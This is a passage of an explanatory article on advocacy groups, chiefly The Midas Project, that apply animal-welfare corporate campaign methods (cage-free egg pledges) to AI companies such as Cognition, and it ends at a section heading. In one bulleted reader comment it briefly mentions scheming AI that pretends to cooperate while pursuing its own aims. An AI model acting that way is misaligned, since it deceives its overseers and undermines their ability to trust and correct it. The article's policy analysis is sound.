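# Advocacy groups that use animal-welfare campaign methods on AI companies

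## What is a corporate campaign, and what has it won for farm animals?

A corporate campaign is organised public pressure on a named company to make a specific change. Trade unions and environmental groups have used the method for decades, and animal advocates have used it to get hens out of cages. Since 2023, a few small advocacy groups have used it on AI companies, hoping to change how they handle safety. The clearest case is The Midas Project, a nonprofit that a former campaigner for the animal charity The Humane League launched publicly in June 2024. Its founder cited the campaigns for caged hens as evidence that this kind of pressure works.

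In campaigners' terms, the target is the company they name, and the ask is the specific change they demand of it. The target can end the campaign by granting the ask. In the egg campaigns, it usually does so with a commitment, which is a public promise to do something by a certain date.

### The steps of a campaign

Two American nonprofits, The Humane League (founded in 2005) and Mercy For Animals, did much to develop the cage-free campaign. The campaign targets battery cages, which are wire cages too small for a hen to spread her wings.

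A corporate campaign starts with the choice of a target. Animal groups learned to begin with small ones. The founder of The Midas Project recalls that they got local restaurants to stop serving foie gras before they took on McDonald's over eggs. Targets don't have to sell to the public. By the same account, the groups did best with foodservice companies, which run canteens for hospitals and universities. These companies have a few very valuable customers, so they have reason to fear that a university will move a multi-million-dollar contract to a rival with better welfare standards.

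Campaigners then approach the company in private to explain what they want and offer guidance on how to do it. They follow up if the company does not answer. If it agrees at this stage, the dispute need not become public.

In most cage-free campaigns, advocates ask a company to buy only cage-free eggs, in all its operations, by a stated year (very often 2025). The deadline matters as much as the eggs, because once it arrives anyone can ask whether the company has done it.

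If the company refuses or stays silent, the campaigners move from private contact to increasingly damaging public pressure. A petition is an early step that takes little effort. The Humane League's *TELL CORPORATE EXECS* lets visitors send a message to executives at six companies, including Unilever and Aldi Süd, demanding that they reinstate their cage-free commitments and publish a timeline. Adverts, protests and letters to customers or investors take more effort and do more damage.

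The campaign in Sinergia Animal's *One Global Promise, Two Standards* (2026) went much further up this ladder. The frozen-food company McCain reported in 2025 that it had met its global cage-free target, but Forno de Minas, a Brazilian company that it owns, now has until 2030. Sinergia Animal, an international animal protection group, protested in São Paulo and then took its demands to Buenos Aires to reach McCain's Latin American leadership. In November 2026 it arrived at the global headquarters in Toronto with activists, leaflets and an LED truck. It also publicised an online statement that 769 McCain employees had signed in support. The ask was modest by comparison with the effort: a public plan for the Brazilian operation before the end of 2026. (All this is the campaigners' own account.)

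Much cage-free campaigning now targets companies that, like McCain, have already made a promise. Campaigners use the same tactics on them that they use to win a pledge.

Once a company agrees, campaigners stop the pressure and praise it publicly, and they praise it again when it delivers. In February, the Open Wing Alliance (2026), a coalition of 84 animal protection organisations that The Humane League founded in 2016, celebrated Lagardère Travel Retail, which runs shops and restaurants in airports and stations, for reaching 100% cage-free sourcing worldwide. Praise rewards the company and also helps campaigners press its competitors, since each pledge makes it harder for others in the sector to claim that the change is impossible. In a January release, the Open Wing Alliance (2026) named nine restaurant companies, including Krispy Kreme and Shake Shack, that had not reported meeting their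 2025 deadlines, and cited The Cheesecake Factory and others as proof that it was possible.

### What companies promised and what they delivered

By the end of 2018, advocates had won more than 413 cage-free commitments in the United States and more than 1,060 elsewhere, according to *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar*, a study by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good. Some of these commitments came from a single hotel or restaurant. The number has since grown to over 2,750 companies, according to *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025).

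By July 2025, companies had fulfilled 92% of their cage-free egg commitments with deadlines of 2024 or earlier, up from 89% a year before. This latest published figure comes from the Open Wing Alliance and is based on 1,147 companies, as Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled* reported.

That is a high rate for voluntary promises, but it relies on companies' own word. The Open Wing Alliance's *2022 cage free egg fulfillment report* (2022) sorts companies by what they publish: "Fulfilled" for a complete transition, "Reporting" for a partial one, and "Not Reporting" where there is no public report. The rate is also a percentage of companies, with a small hotel counted the same as a supermarket chain. If the companies that lag buy the most eggs, the share of hens out of cages will be lower than 92%.

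The rise from 89% is also hard to interpret. For the earlier year, Food Industry Executive reported that companies had fulfilled 1,199 of the 1,342 policies due by 2023. Adding another year of deadlines should have made the total larger, but it fell to 1,147. The Alliance probably counted policies one year and companies the next. If so, the change in counting may explain part of the three-point rise.

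More important, the 92% leaves out the largest group of deadlines. More than 1,000 of the policies that Food Industry Executive described, almost 40% of the total, were due in 2025, and reports since then have been mixed. The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026) credited Hershey, Danone and Campbell's with full transitions, but found that Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods had removed their policies and missed the deadline. Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare* reported that the supermarket chain had also missed its 2025 promise.

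The retreat is clearest in Asia. According to LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release about a protest in Bangkok, ten international companies that had promised cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025 had not confirmed by early November 2026 that they had met that promise in the region. IHG, the hotel group, reported that 99.2% of its American hotels were in line with its commitment, but none in Greater China. Sodexo extended its timeline to as late as 2035 for countries where supply is still developing. In September, Kraft Heinz issued a policy that commits it to cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe. Unilever had reached 100% in those two regions but only 7% in Asia and Oceania as of 2023, its latest figure. It said it would end its global commitment. Just over a year earlier, Food Processing had listed Unilever among the companies praised for their progress.

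Still, the American cage-free flock grew from just under 17 million hens at the start of 2016, or 5.7% of all laying hens, to 66.7 million, or 19.8%, in June 2019, according to the Rethink Priorities study. By August 2025 the share was 45.7%, and a year later The Humane League described it as nearly half. In a survey cited in the study, 31 egg producers had predicted an average of 43% for 2025, with individual answers ranging from 20% to 100%. The share has grown about eightfold in a decade, but it is still well short of the 62–80% that, according to the study, would be needed by 2026 to keep every American pledge.

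Campaigns for broilers, the chickens raised for meat, have a more limited record. Advocates ask companies for several changes at once, including slower-growing breeds and more space, which makes the request more expensive to meet and harder to explain. By the end of 2018, they had won more than 107 such commitments in the United States and 17 in Europe. Seventeen American producers and processors had promised to supply chickens that met these commitments. When Rethink Priorities looked, however, nobody seemed to be tracking whether the buyers were on course to fulfill them.

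### Chicken-years per dollar

The best-known attempt to put a value on all this is the same Rethink Priorities study, by the researcher Saulius Šimčikas. He estimated how many years of chicken life the campaigns affected for each dollar that charities spent on them, counting cage-free and broiler commitments from every charity in every country between 2005 and the end of 2018. In outline the calculation is:

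chicken-years per dollar = (birds a year under pledges − birds that would have had the change anyway) × share of the promise that companies keep × years the change lasts ÷ dollars spent

Šimčikas took the number of birds from unpublished estimates by Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of farm-animal work. Bollard estimated 210–270 million hens a year in the United States and 100–300 million elsewhere. Šimčikas judged that 79–180 million of these would have been cage-free without any campaign, for example because of state laws or because German egg farms had already largely abandoned cages. That left 240–390 million. He expected companies to keep 48–84% of their promises on eggs. His estimate for broilers was very uncertain, with a range of 1–94% and a mean of 24%.

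The other large unknown is how long the campaigns' effect lasts. Šimčikas used 4 to 36 years. In an earlier estimate, Bollard assumed that the campaigns only brought pledges forward by five years, and called this very conservative, since companies might otherwise never have dropped cages.

Šimčikas's cost estimate includes the campaigns themselves, undercover investigations on farms, research and administration. It leaves out volunteers' time, campaigns for legislation, and the future cost of making companies keep their promises. He acknowledged that advocates would probably spend money on enforcing those promises, as they did with the protests in Toronto and Bangkok.

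He estimated 9 to 120 chicken-years per dollar. A chicken-year here is a year that one bird lives under the changed conditions, and it doesn't measure how much better that year is. The range is a subjective 90% interval, meaning he thought there was a 90% chance that it contained the true figure. Even on very pessimistic assumptions, he got more than one chicken-year per dollar.

Later estimates have been both lower and higher. *Cost-effectiveness of corporate campaigns for chicken welfare* splits the original estimate into 54 chicken-years per dollar for cage-free campaigns and 15 for broiler campaigns, then reduces each to a fifth, giving 10.8 and 3. It applies this discount because Open Philanthropy judged that an extra dollar now buys about a fifth of what the average dollar bought in the period Šimčikas studied. Šimčikas later made a more detailed estimate that covered legislative as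 well as corporate reforms. He got 65 chicken-years per dollar for 2019 and 2020, and a figure about 2.5 times higher for 2016 to 2018, which would be above the top of his original range. He could not make the calculation public, so it deserves less weight than an estimate that outsiders can check.

The remaining dispute is mostly about how much campaigns contributed to the changes. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, an analysis by a research group that serves animal advocates, warns that a rise in pledges does not prove that outreach caused it. Laws are another possible cause. The European Union banned battery cages from 2012, and ten American states have banned them or restricted the sale of eggs from them. Šimčikas subtracted hens from his estimate to account for these laws, but he noted that corporate campaigns may have made the laws easier to pass, in which case he subtracted too many.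 People also disagree about what additional funding would achieve. Nobody can yet replace his forecasts of how far companies would keep their pledges with a result for the 2025 deadlines.

### Why the method suits food companies

A company has reason to give in when meeting the campaigners' demand would hurt it less than the campaign would. Campaigns can hurt food companies because their customers already dislike cages. According to a figure cited by The Humane League, 85% of American adults find it unacceptable to confine hens in cages. Campaigners therefore only have to connect a brand people know with a practice they already oppose.

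The cost of meeting the demand, meanwhile, is limited. A restaurant chain buys eggs rather than keeping hens, so it changes what it orders and pays more for one ingredient. It has years to find suppliers or alter recipes to use fewer eggs. Announcing the pledge costs almost nothing, which probably helps explain why so many companies signed and why some backed out when they had to start paying.

The demand is also precise, since a certifier can visit a barn and check whether the hens are in cages. A company can publish its progress as a percentage, and campaigners can cite that figure to hold the company to its goal.

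Even so, whether a company has kept its promise is more open to dispute than one might expect. IHG reports compliance as a share of its hotels, while Marriott reports it as a share of its spending on eggs. The Open Wing Alliance openly stated that Lagardère's 100% in Asia consists of 62% cage-free eggs that it physically bought and 38% credits. With a credit, a company pays towards cage-free production elsewhere instead of receiving those eggs. The Alliance counts this as a promise kept, though a stricter judge might not. But people on both sides of such a dispute know what a cage is and can say what further evidence would settle it.

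### What campaigners first asked of AI companies

In the first AI campaigns, advocates asked companies for a document, such as a safety policy, and for the tests behind it. When The Midas Project launched its campaign against Cognition, a startup that sells an autonomous coding agent, it demanded a safety policy like those leading AI companies had begun to publish.

A frontier safety policy is a company's published rules for testing its most capable models for severe risks and responding to any it finds. In a typical policy, the company names the dangers that concern it, describes the level of ability at which a model would become dangerous, and states what it will do when a model reaches that level, such as tighten security, limit who may use the model, or halt its release. In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, a month before the launch, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies.

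A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. A tester might ask a model to break into a practice computer network, then record how far it gets and how much human help it needs. Another might check whether the model can correct mistakes that would stop a beginner from completing a laboratory procedure. Without these tests, the company cannot know whether a model has reached the level at which the policy's rules apply.

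## Why did The Midas Project expect the method to work on AI companies?

In an August post, *Corporate campaigns work*, Harris (2023) suggested that people worried about AI should copy the animal campaigners. The post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who compare ways of doing good. Harris saw research bodies such as GovAI, which studies AI policy, at one end of the field and the protest group PauseAI at the other, but no group between them like The Humane League, whose paid staff keep up steady pressure on particular companies.

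Tyler Johnston replied that he had recently left The Humane League's corporate campaigns to explore using the method on AI companies. In the same reply, he gave several reasons it might fail. He still went on to found The Midas Project, and his reasons include most of the serious objections to it.

Johnston had also worked for the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to animal products. He founded The Midas Project in early 2024 and launched it publicly a few months later. It is named after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that he could not eat. The group borrows the comparison from AI experts such as Stuart Russell, who use the myth to describe a powerful system with a badly specified goal. The group says it supports technology in general.

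### Money and staff

In its first months, The Midas Project had less than $25,000 and some volunteers. In late 2024, it published a funding appeal in which Johnston described himself as its only full-time employee. Its largest institutional grant so far was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which supports work on risks to humanity's future. That was about a fifth of what he had asked for, and he was seeking the other $119,000. He had about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants, enough for roughly a year. Another $30,000 would have let him hire a second person, which he thought would help more than anything else.

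Some institutional funders had told him that they found it hard to support such adversarial work because of the legal and reputational risk, so he relied mostly on individual donors.

The Midas Project accepts no direct contributions from companies in the industries it monitors, and nothing from those companies' leaders. It may also decline any gift that could compromise its editorial independence, or appear to. As worded, the rule does not exclude donations from ordinary employees of AI companies or from people who invest in them, so the group must judge those cases itself. Landymore reported in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* that Johnston has also denied taking money from Elon Musk, who owns a competitor of OpenAI.

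The group has certainly grown beyond one person's campaigns, but its current size is less clear. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) described it as a group that investigates AI companies and runs a publication, ModelRepublic. In *Guess Who Doesn’t Think Human Extinction is Sci Fi?*, the journalist Woodhouse announced that he now works for the group making YouTube videos. The Midas Project says most people who take part in its campaigns are still unpaid volunteers.

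When the group launched, one reader complained that its website named no staff or funders, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a competitor of the target was behind it. Johnston answered that campaigning nonprofits rarely list their teams, that the law would make the group's finances public in annual filings, and that contributors might make powerful enemies. Another reader thought this was a poor fit for a new organisation that needed credibility with policymakers. That criticism seems fair to me. It applies to newcomers in general, and more so to a group whose main demand is that companies disclose things.

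### The market-failure argument

In its launch post, The Midas Project blamed the risks of AI at least partly on a market failure, in which people following their own interests produce a result that most of them would not choose. AI companies are in a race, so even the most cautious have to move fast and cut corners. Consumers broadly agree that the risks are serious and that the industry should slow down, but using AI products day to day doesn't remind them of this worry, and they have no obvious way to act on it together.

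Johnston says that people who worry about AI lack a Schelling point, an option that people converge on without consulting each other because it stands out. A shopper who dislikes cages can look for a carton marked cage-free, knowing that other shoppers are doing the same. Someone who worries about AI can cancel a subscription, but the company won't know why.

Regulation is the usual remedy for a market failure, and Johnston thought it was the most promising one here too. He turned to voluntary measures for the time being because governments were moving too slowly and researchers did not yet know which safeguards would prove most useful. Without that knowledge, even a government that acted quickly would have struggled to decide what to require of companies.

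A campaign is supposed to give a company more to gain from taking voluntary measures. Johnston planned to single out companies that had fallen behind their competitors on safety. He hoped for a race to the top, in which companies compete to earn the public's trust, and he credited animal groups with starting one among American food companies.

Johnston also pointed to genetically modified crops and nuclear power, where he thought public advocacy had been too effective for society's good. These examples support him less than they seem to, because opponents of both technologies achieved much of their effect through government bans, moratoria and licensing, and he wanted a method that would work while governments were still deciding what to do.

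The weakest part of the argument is the public's concern. Johnston had earlier warned against relying on polls that show majority support for a pause in AI development. Almost half of American adults also tell pollsters that they support a ban on factory farming, but they plainly don't shop or vote that way. He saw a lack of people who would count AI among the issues that decide their vote. Similarly, a customer who worries about AI may not change supplier over it. The egg campaigns show that this kind of campaign can still succeed, because a company may give in if it has some reason to fear what its customers might do.

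### When a company gives in

While he worked on animal campaigns, Johnston came to think that a target's decision was mostly a simple financial comparison. The company gives in if

expected cost of withstanding the campaign ≥ expected cost of granting the ask

A company deciding whether to resist a campaign or grant its ask considers more than the direct expense of each. The harm from resisting depends on how bad publicity affects sales, employee morale, relations with business partners and the chance of regulation. Granting the ask is more attractive if the change is good for the company's image, but less so if executives fear that other activists will then see them as an easy target.

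Johnston called this an oversimplification, because people at companies sometimes just want to do the right thing. He also warned that he was speculating from experience, without statistics. Still, he thought something like it explained the vast majority of the variation in which targets give in. Outsiders rarely see a company's estimates, so they can't easily check this. They can explain any outcome afterwards by assuming that the company expected the campaign to be expensive if it gave in and cheap if it refused. The rule is more useful for comparing asks, because it is often obvious which one would cost a company more.

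It also implies that campaigns are useful only for asks whose cost to the company falls in a middle range. If a safeguard costs a company almost nothing, Johnston noted, people who work with the company in private should be able to get it without a campaign. If it costs far more than any campaign could, the company will endure the campaign rather than agree. He thought this partly explained why years of bad publicity had not slowed the fossil fuel industry much, since selling more oil is worth more to the industry than a good reputation.

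### Three cases with invented numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. They show how the rule works and are not estimates for any real company.

The first example is a catering company that spends $10 million a year on eggs. Cage-free eggs would cost 15% more, which comes to $1.5 million a year, or $7.5 million over five years. If the company refuses to switch, it estimates a 20% chance of losing customers worth $45 million in profit over the same period, an expected loss of $9 million. Public relations and managers' time would cost another $1 million. The expected cost of refusing is therefore $10 million, compared with $7.5 million for switching, so the company switches.

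Now suppose campaigners ask an AI company to publish a safety policy. Publishing would cost $3 million: $1 million to draft the policy and have lawyers check it, and $2 million to run the tests it describes. If the company refuses, it sees a 1% chance of losing business customers worth $200 million in profit, an expected loss of $2 million. It also expects to spend $2 million more on recruitment, because some researchers would rather work elsewhere. Refusing would therefore cost $4 million, so the company publishes.

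Suppose the campaigners instead ask the same company to delay its next model by three months, with a campaign no more threatening than before. The delay would cost the company $200 million in profit. The company also sees a 5% chance that a competitor would use those months to take a lasting lead, which would cost it $10 billion. That risk adds $500 million to the expected cost of the delay.

| Invented example | Cost of withstanding the campaign | Cost of granting the ask | What the rule predicts |
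|---|---|---|---|
| Food company buys cage-free eggs | $10 million | $7.5 million | It gives in |
| AI company publishes a safety policy | $4 million | $3 million | It gives in |
| AI company delays a model by three months | $4 million | $700 million | It holds out |

The campaigners would have to do 175 times as much damage to win the delay as to win a document. Even if the numbers changed a good deal, documents would still be easier to win than restraint.

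A serious frontier safety policy, however, includes a promise to hold back a model that fails its tests. If the company sees a 10% chance that this promise will one day force a three-month delay, it will refuse, because the policy costs it $3 million plus a tenth of $700 million, or $73 million in all. On these figures, it agrees only if it puts the chance of a delay below about 1 in 700, or expects to be able to rewrite the policy before it takes effect. The rule therefore predicts that the easiest documents to win will be the ones least likely to stop a company from doing anything.

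AI companies may still hold a model back without being pressured. If managers thought that three more months of testing would remove a 7% chance of a $10 billion accident, the delay would pay for itself and they would choose it without any campaign, so campaigners could claim little credit for it.

The rule leaves out a target's option to fight back. Johnston knew of this option from animal advocacy, where companies often threaten defamation suits to scare critics, whether or not the criticism is true. He quoted a writer on defamation law who warns that a defendant can win the case and still pay tens of thousands of dollars in legal fees. One such case could have used up all the money The Midas Project had in its first months. A rich company may lose less by making the campaign stop than by granting the ask or enduring the pressure.

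### How AI companies differ from egg buyers

Johnston's biggest worry in 2023 was that there might be no limit to what an AI company could lose by falling behind. A food company can calculate the most that cage-free eggs will cost it, but an AI company that slows down may lose its market. Johnston observed that Google had more than 90% of web search and still went into what it called "code red" when Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing.

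The answer Johnston got on the forum was that the race also makes AI companies more vulnerable, because if a small delay is so expensive, a campaign can put strong pressure on a company by threatening to cause one. He accepted the point and became much less certain of his worry. Judging by the invented numbers, he seems to have conceded a little too much. A three-month delay that costs $700 million costs nearly $8 million a day, so a company would save money by adopting a $3 million policy to avoid a campaign that would cost it one day of work. But agreeing to a three-month delay would make financial sense only if the campaign would otherwise hold the company up for about three months. The reply is therefore a reason to expect that campaigns can win written policies, but it is little reason to expect that they can win restraint, because the race raises the cost of restraint at least as fast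 as it raises the cost of bad publicity. It is also not obvious how a petition or an advert would slow a company's research at all.

A reader of the launch post objected that animal campaigns had only moved companies that sell to consumers, whereas autonomous coding agents are products for businesses. Johnston cited the foodservice companies as counterexamples, then gave figures from Chicken Watch, a site that records animal-welfare pledges. It listed 586 pledges from food manufacturers and 60 from distributors. The reader withdrew the objection.

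The figures are weaker evidence than they look, as The Midas Project partly acknowledged. Many manufacturers sell packaged food under their own brand, which effectively makes them consumer companies. Johnston's clearest counterexample was the poultry producer Perdue Farms, which had made a commitment on broilers. The 60 distributors are better evidence, but they make up less than a tenth of the 646 pledges.

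Johnston said that universities and hospitals press their caterers because students and patients dislike cages, so the caterers are only one step removed from public opinion. Public opinion may have less influence on companies that sell coding agents, because their customers are software teams, and few of the people who use those teams' software will ever ask which tool wrote the code. A software team also has more to lose by switching, because giving up the best coding agent means worse code, while a university that changes caterers gets much the same lunch. Business customers do have their own reasons to want a safe tool, such as not having it delete their data, but those reasons only partly overlap with the severe risks that a frontier safety policy is about.

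The same reader suggested that campaigners might be aiming at the wrong audience and should speak mainly to employees, policymakers and investors. AI companies probably fear losing staff to competitors more than food companies do, and they also have to worry about regulation, but they may care less about their public image. Johnston took the advice well. It fits his rule, because he had already listed employees and regulation among the things that make a campaign hard to withstand. The Midas Project now describes its work in similar terms. It tries to mobilise employees, customers and allied organisations, and it publishes scorecards and memos for regulators and investors as well as the public.

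But employees are also the people a campaign can most easily alienate. In the funding appeal, Johnston said one of the strongest arguments against funding him was that his work might polarise staff at AI companies and turn them against safety concerns. The Midas Project gave donors no evidence on how likely that was. The risk seems greatest, and most harmful, at companies where many safety-minded employees already argue for caution from the inside. If outsiders attack the company, those employees may feel they have to defend it, or their colleagues may start to see safety as a cause that belongs to the company's critics. Johnston's plan to target the least responsible companies reduces this risk, but those companies also have fewer sympathetic staff to respond to the pressure.

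Campaigners also need to know exactly what to ask for, and in 2023 Johnston found that they did not. To demand an outside audit, campaigners have to say what the auditor will examine, who will do it and which models it covers, and the policy experts he spoke to were still working that out. A food company will readily say it is committed to animal welfare, but it is much more reluctant to promise eggs that meet a named cage-free standard, because it can be caught breaking that promise. Johnston feared that AI companies would make only vague commitments, and he thought the voluntary ones they had recently made with the White House were of this kind.

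Animal groups had faced the same difficulty with broilers. They wanted slower-growing chickens before anyone knew which breeds were best. So they asked companies to promise that by 2024 they would use breeds approved by G.A.P., an animal-welfare certifier. G.A.P. had not yet chosen the breeds, because it was waiting for research from the University of Guelph. Johnston wanted a trusted body to approve AI safety tests in the same way, so that companies could promise to run whatever tests it approved and publish the results.

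Someone on the forum asked whether organisations developing such tests, such as Apollo Research, could fill the role. Johnston thought they were more like the breeders than the certifier. A company would not want to commit permanently to one supplier of tests, and campaigners would worry that the supplier might lower its standards later.

By the launch, he was using the existing practices of leading AI companies in place of the certifier's rules, and he asked his first target to match those practices. This made the request concrete and hard to dismiss as unreasonable. It also meant that the industry set its own standard, so the request would become weaker if the leading companies weakened their policies.

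Johnston thought the public message could be less exact than the demand made to the company. Most people, in his view, do not notice the difference between a claim that a company's models are unsafe and a claim that its policy on models is unsafe. They conclude that the company is doing something bad with AI, which is enough to create pressure. Precision matters when campaigners talk to the company or to legislators. He said that vague protests had won detailed policies in animal advocacy. However, supporters who never understood the demand cannot tell whether the company has met it.

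### Punishing partial progress

Johnston was also worried that a campaign could work and still make things worse. The advocacy group Control AI had run adverts that attacked companies' safety policies as inadequate and quoted company leaders on the danger of catastrophe. In *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, Johnston thought these adverts punished behaviour he wanted to encourage. He wanted leaders to speak openly about extreme risks and companies to publish safety policies, even if the first ones were not good enough. A leader whose candour ends up in a hostile advert will probably be less candid next time, and a company that gets more criticism for a weak policy than it got for having none has an incentive not to publish one.

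This follows from his cost rule. For the invented AI company described earlier, silence costs $4 million and a policy costs $3 million. If campaigners praise the policy and end their campaign, publishing is cheaper. If they call the policy a sham and do another $5 million of damage, publishing costs $8 million in total and the company is better off staying silent.

Johnston cited Mercy For Animals, an animal advocacy group that commended the fast-food chain Popeyes for a commitment on broiler chickens. He doubted that anyone at the group believed Popeyes had ended animal abuse in its supply chain. The praise was a signal to Popeyes and its competitors that a company would be rewarded for moving ahead of the others. He compared the situation to a repeated game, in which one should cooperate whenever the other player does what one wants and retaliate only when it does not.

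Readers disagreed with Johnston on two grounds. One reader said Control AI might think that a company building something its own leaders believe could kill everyone is already defecting, and that the public has a right to know about the contradiction. Johnston agreed that the public should know, but he objected to using the quotations to discredit a safety policy.

Another reader cited the radical flank effect, the idea that extreme activists make moderate demands look more acceptable. On this view, more pressure is nearly always better, and one group can threaten companies while another offers them rewards. The reader also thought company leaders would almost certainly not fall silent, because they would lose control of the public debate.

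Johnston replied that the effect, if real, applies to extreme action on an issue in general, and that attacking a particular reform doesn't necessarily make that reform more likely. The closest parallel he could think of was animal activists who call cage-free eggs a scam. In his experience, they had only strengthened the myth that the change was meaningless, despite evidence that it cut the time hens spend suffering by nearly half. The reader changed his mind and retracted his comment.

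Johnston's logic seems right, but the evidence for it is one campaigner's memory of egg campaigns, and nobody in the exchange measured how much companies hold back after criticism. Promising to end criticism also works as an incentive only if the campaigner can end it, and no single group controls all the criticism an AI company gets. A company that satisfies The Midas Project may still face protests from PauseAI. Johnston was a volunteer and board member for PauseAI when he launched his own group, and he said he wanted a movement in which some organisations perhaps never offer companies such incentives. His only condition was that those organisations should not aim at partial improvements, and he had no means of enforcing it.

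Praise is risky when campaigners are asking for a written policy. In the same post, Johnston warned that campaigns can easily push companies to look better without being better. If the policies that bind a company least are the easiest to win, campaigners who reward every policy will get many weak ones unless they later check what the company did.

### Critical mass

The Midas Project told donors that, as of late 2024, it had no strong record on its main goal of changing how AI companies govern themselves and test for risks. Johnston attributed this to the group's small size. He believed that until a group reaches a critical mass, companies do not take the threat to their reputation seriously and the group achieves nothing.

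Under the cost rule, if resisting a campaign would cost a company slightly less than granting the demand, the company has no reason to offer half of what campaigners want, unless that would end the campaign. To win the policy in the invented example, a group with a budget of $25,000 would have to threaten the company with losses of $3 million, 120 times that budget. Animal groups can make such threats because executives have seen what happened to earlier targets. A new group has no earlier targets, so it has to win its first campaign without that reputation.

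The claim makes the method hard to test, because a failed campaign could mean either that the group was too small or that the method doesn't work on AI companies. The group was asking donors to fund its growth based on results that would come only after it had grown. Johnston said openly that he thought most of the value of a donation was speculative. When he ranked his own group first in a vote among charities on the forum, he admitted that its record was no stronger than that of many others on the list. His case rested on the method's success in other movements, his own experience with it, and the fact that almost nobody else was using it against catastrophic risks from AI.

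He said that at some point, without signs of clear impact, the group would consider closing or moving to neighbouring issues or strategies. He added that he might rather close it than run it indefinitely at the size it was then. He named no date and did not define clear impact, so his statement was much vaguer than the promises he wanted from companies.

The Midas Project has not closed, and in November 2025 Johnston still argued for the method in a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)* (2025). The institute listed among the episode's subjects the use of animal-rights watchdog tactics on AI companies and the power of public pressure over much larger opponents. The Midas Project's work has shifted, however. At its launch, the group planned a series of campaigns against companies that were behind on safety. It now calls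 itself a watchdog and uses most of its home page for investigations, a tracker, an open letter and its publication. This could be the change of strategy Johnston had described, or an attempt to build the reputation he thought the early campaigns lacked.

In 2024 he dealt with the threshold by starting with Cognition, a company small enough to fall below it. He expected campaigns against larger companies to need more resources to win, which ruled out the largest AI developers for the time being. Cognition made a risky product, had published nothing about safety, and was in his judgement too small to ignore a campaign.

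## What came of the first campaign, against Cognition?

When The Midas Project began its campaign, Cognition was less than a year old and had raised hundreds of millions of dollars at a valuation of $2 billion. Its product, Devin, is an agent that takes on a programming task, browses the web, and writes and runs the code. Some of Cognition's early marketing had been misleading, but The Midas Project still thought Devin was very capable and high-risk.

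The group first approached Cognition privately, as animal campaigners do, with an email asking whether the company assessed the risks of its product. Nobody replied. On 13 June 2024 the group went public with Johnston's *Announcing The Midas Project* (2024), which called on Cognition to release "an industry-standard evaluation-based safety policy", meaning a frontier safety policy built around dangerous-capability evaluations.

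That standard was very new, since the first AI company to publish such a policy did so in September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, had three policies to compare in August 2024, according to the later edition of its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). More were coming because of the Seoul commitments, so Cognition was behind mainly because it had announced no plan to write one.

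The Midas Project set no deadline in its launch post, which made its demand looser than a typical cage-free one. It is also slightly unclear what would have satisfied the group. It asked for a policy in the launch post, but in its funding appeal later that year it described the campaign as a call for Cognition to conduct evaluations. A company could do either without the other.

Supporters could sign a petition, share the campaign on Twitter or join an "action hub", a website that gave volunteers small tasks. One early task was to email and call specific stakeholders. The group used the hub for all its work, and by late 2024 it had about 60 users. That many people could send a lot of email, but they were unlikely to drive away many of Cognition's customers.

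### Was Cognition the right target?

One reader of the launch post wanted the group to target developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products, instead of Cognition. To this reader, Cognition seemed to be a "wrapper", a company that takes someone else's model and adds scaffolding, the tools and instructions that let a model act as an agent. It might also train the model further, using less than about 1% of the computing power of the original training.

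The discussion archived as *Is there a reason it’s impossible to find out who is involved* preserves the reader's three reasons for giving wrappers a low priority:

- Much of the danger from scheming AI, which pretends to cooperate while pursuing its own aims, would come from models that developers use internally to do AI research.
- Wrapper companies that make agents useful for AI research would probably fade or get bought, because the big developers would want to build such agents themselves. (The reader allowed that the campaign might still be useful if a developer bought Cognition.)
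- It is unclear whether faster progress in scaffolding is good or bad for safety.

Johnston largely agreed that foundation model developers mattered more, and said he hadn't thought much about the third point. But he said he had chosen Cognition to build a reputation on a target he could beat, as animal groups had done with local restaurants. He hoped to move on to large companies faster than the animal groups had, because he thought there was less time.

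He could have pushed back harder, because scaffolding can make a model much more dangerous. A few weeks after the launch, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described an example in his newsletter, *Import AI 378* (Clark, 2024). Google had built a system called Naptime, which gives a language model tools such as a debugger so that it can hunt for security flaws in code. Google used it mostly with GPT-4, an existing OpenAI model. The top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on one set of hacking tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on a harder set. These are Google's own figures, and Google described the security research as rather basic. Still, if tools can make that much difference, a developer that tests its model without them may badly underestimate what a product like Devin can do, which is a reason to ask the company that adds the tools to run its own tests.

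The prediction that wrappers would fade or get bought has so far held up poorly for Cognition. The company said its revenue in September 2026 was running at more than $1 billion a year, according to UA.News' *Cognition unveils Devin Bots for managing AI agents*. But the reader was right that wrappers are under pressure. Shao (2026), in *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent*, presented Cognition's newest product as a competitor to OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet, so two of Cognition's model suppliers now also compete with it.

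Cognition has also become less of a wrapper around other developers' models. It described its SWE-1.5 as a "frontier-size model" with hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. We can't tell from the size alone whether Cognition trained it from scratch or adapted another developer's model. In 2026 the company began to build out a training programme while still offering customers the best models from other developers, according to Cognition's *More Devins in More Places*. So what the campaign asked for fits the company better now than in 2024.

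The weaker part of Johnston's answer was the comparison with restaurants. Cognition was small next to OpenAI, but unlike a local restaurant, it had hundreds of millions of dollars from investors to live on while campaigners put off its customers. A restaurant also gives up very little when it takes foie gras off the menu, whereas Cognition would have had to design tests for dangerous abilities, or pay someone else to, when hardly any companies had done so.

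### The policy Cognition published

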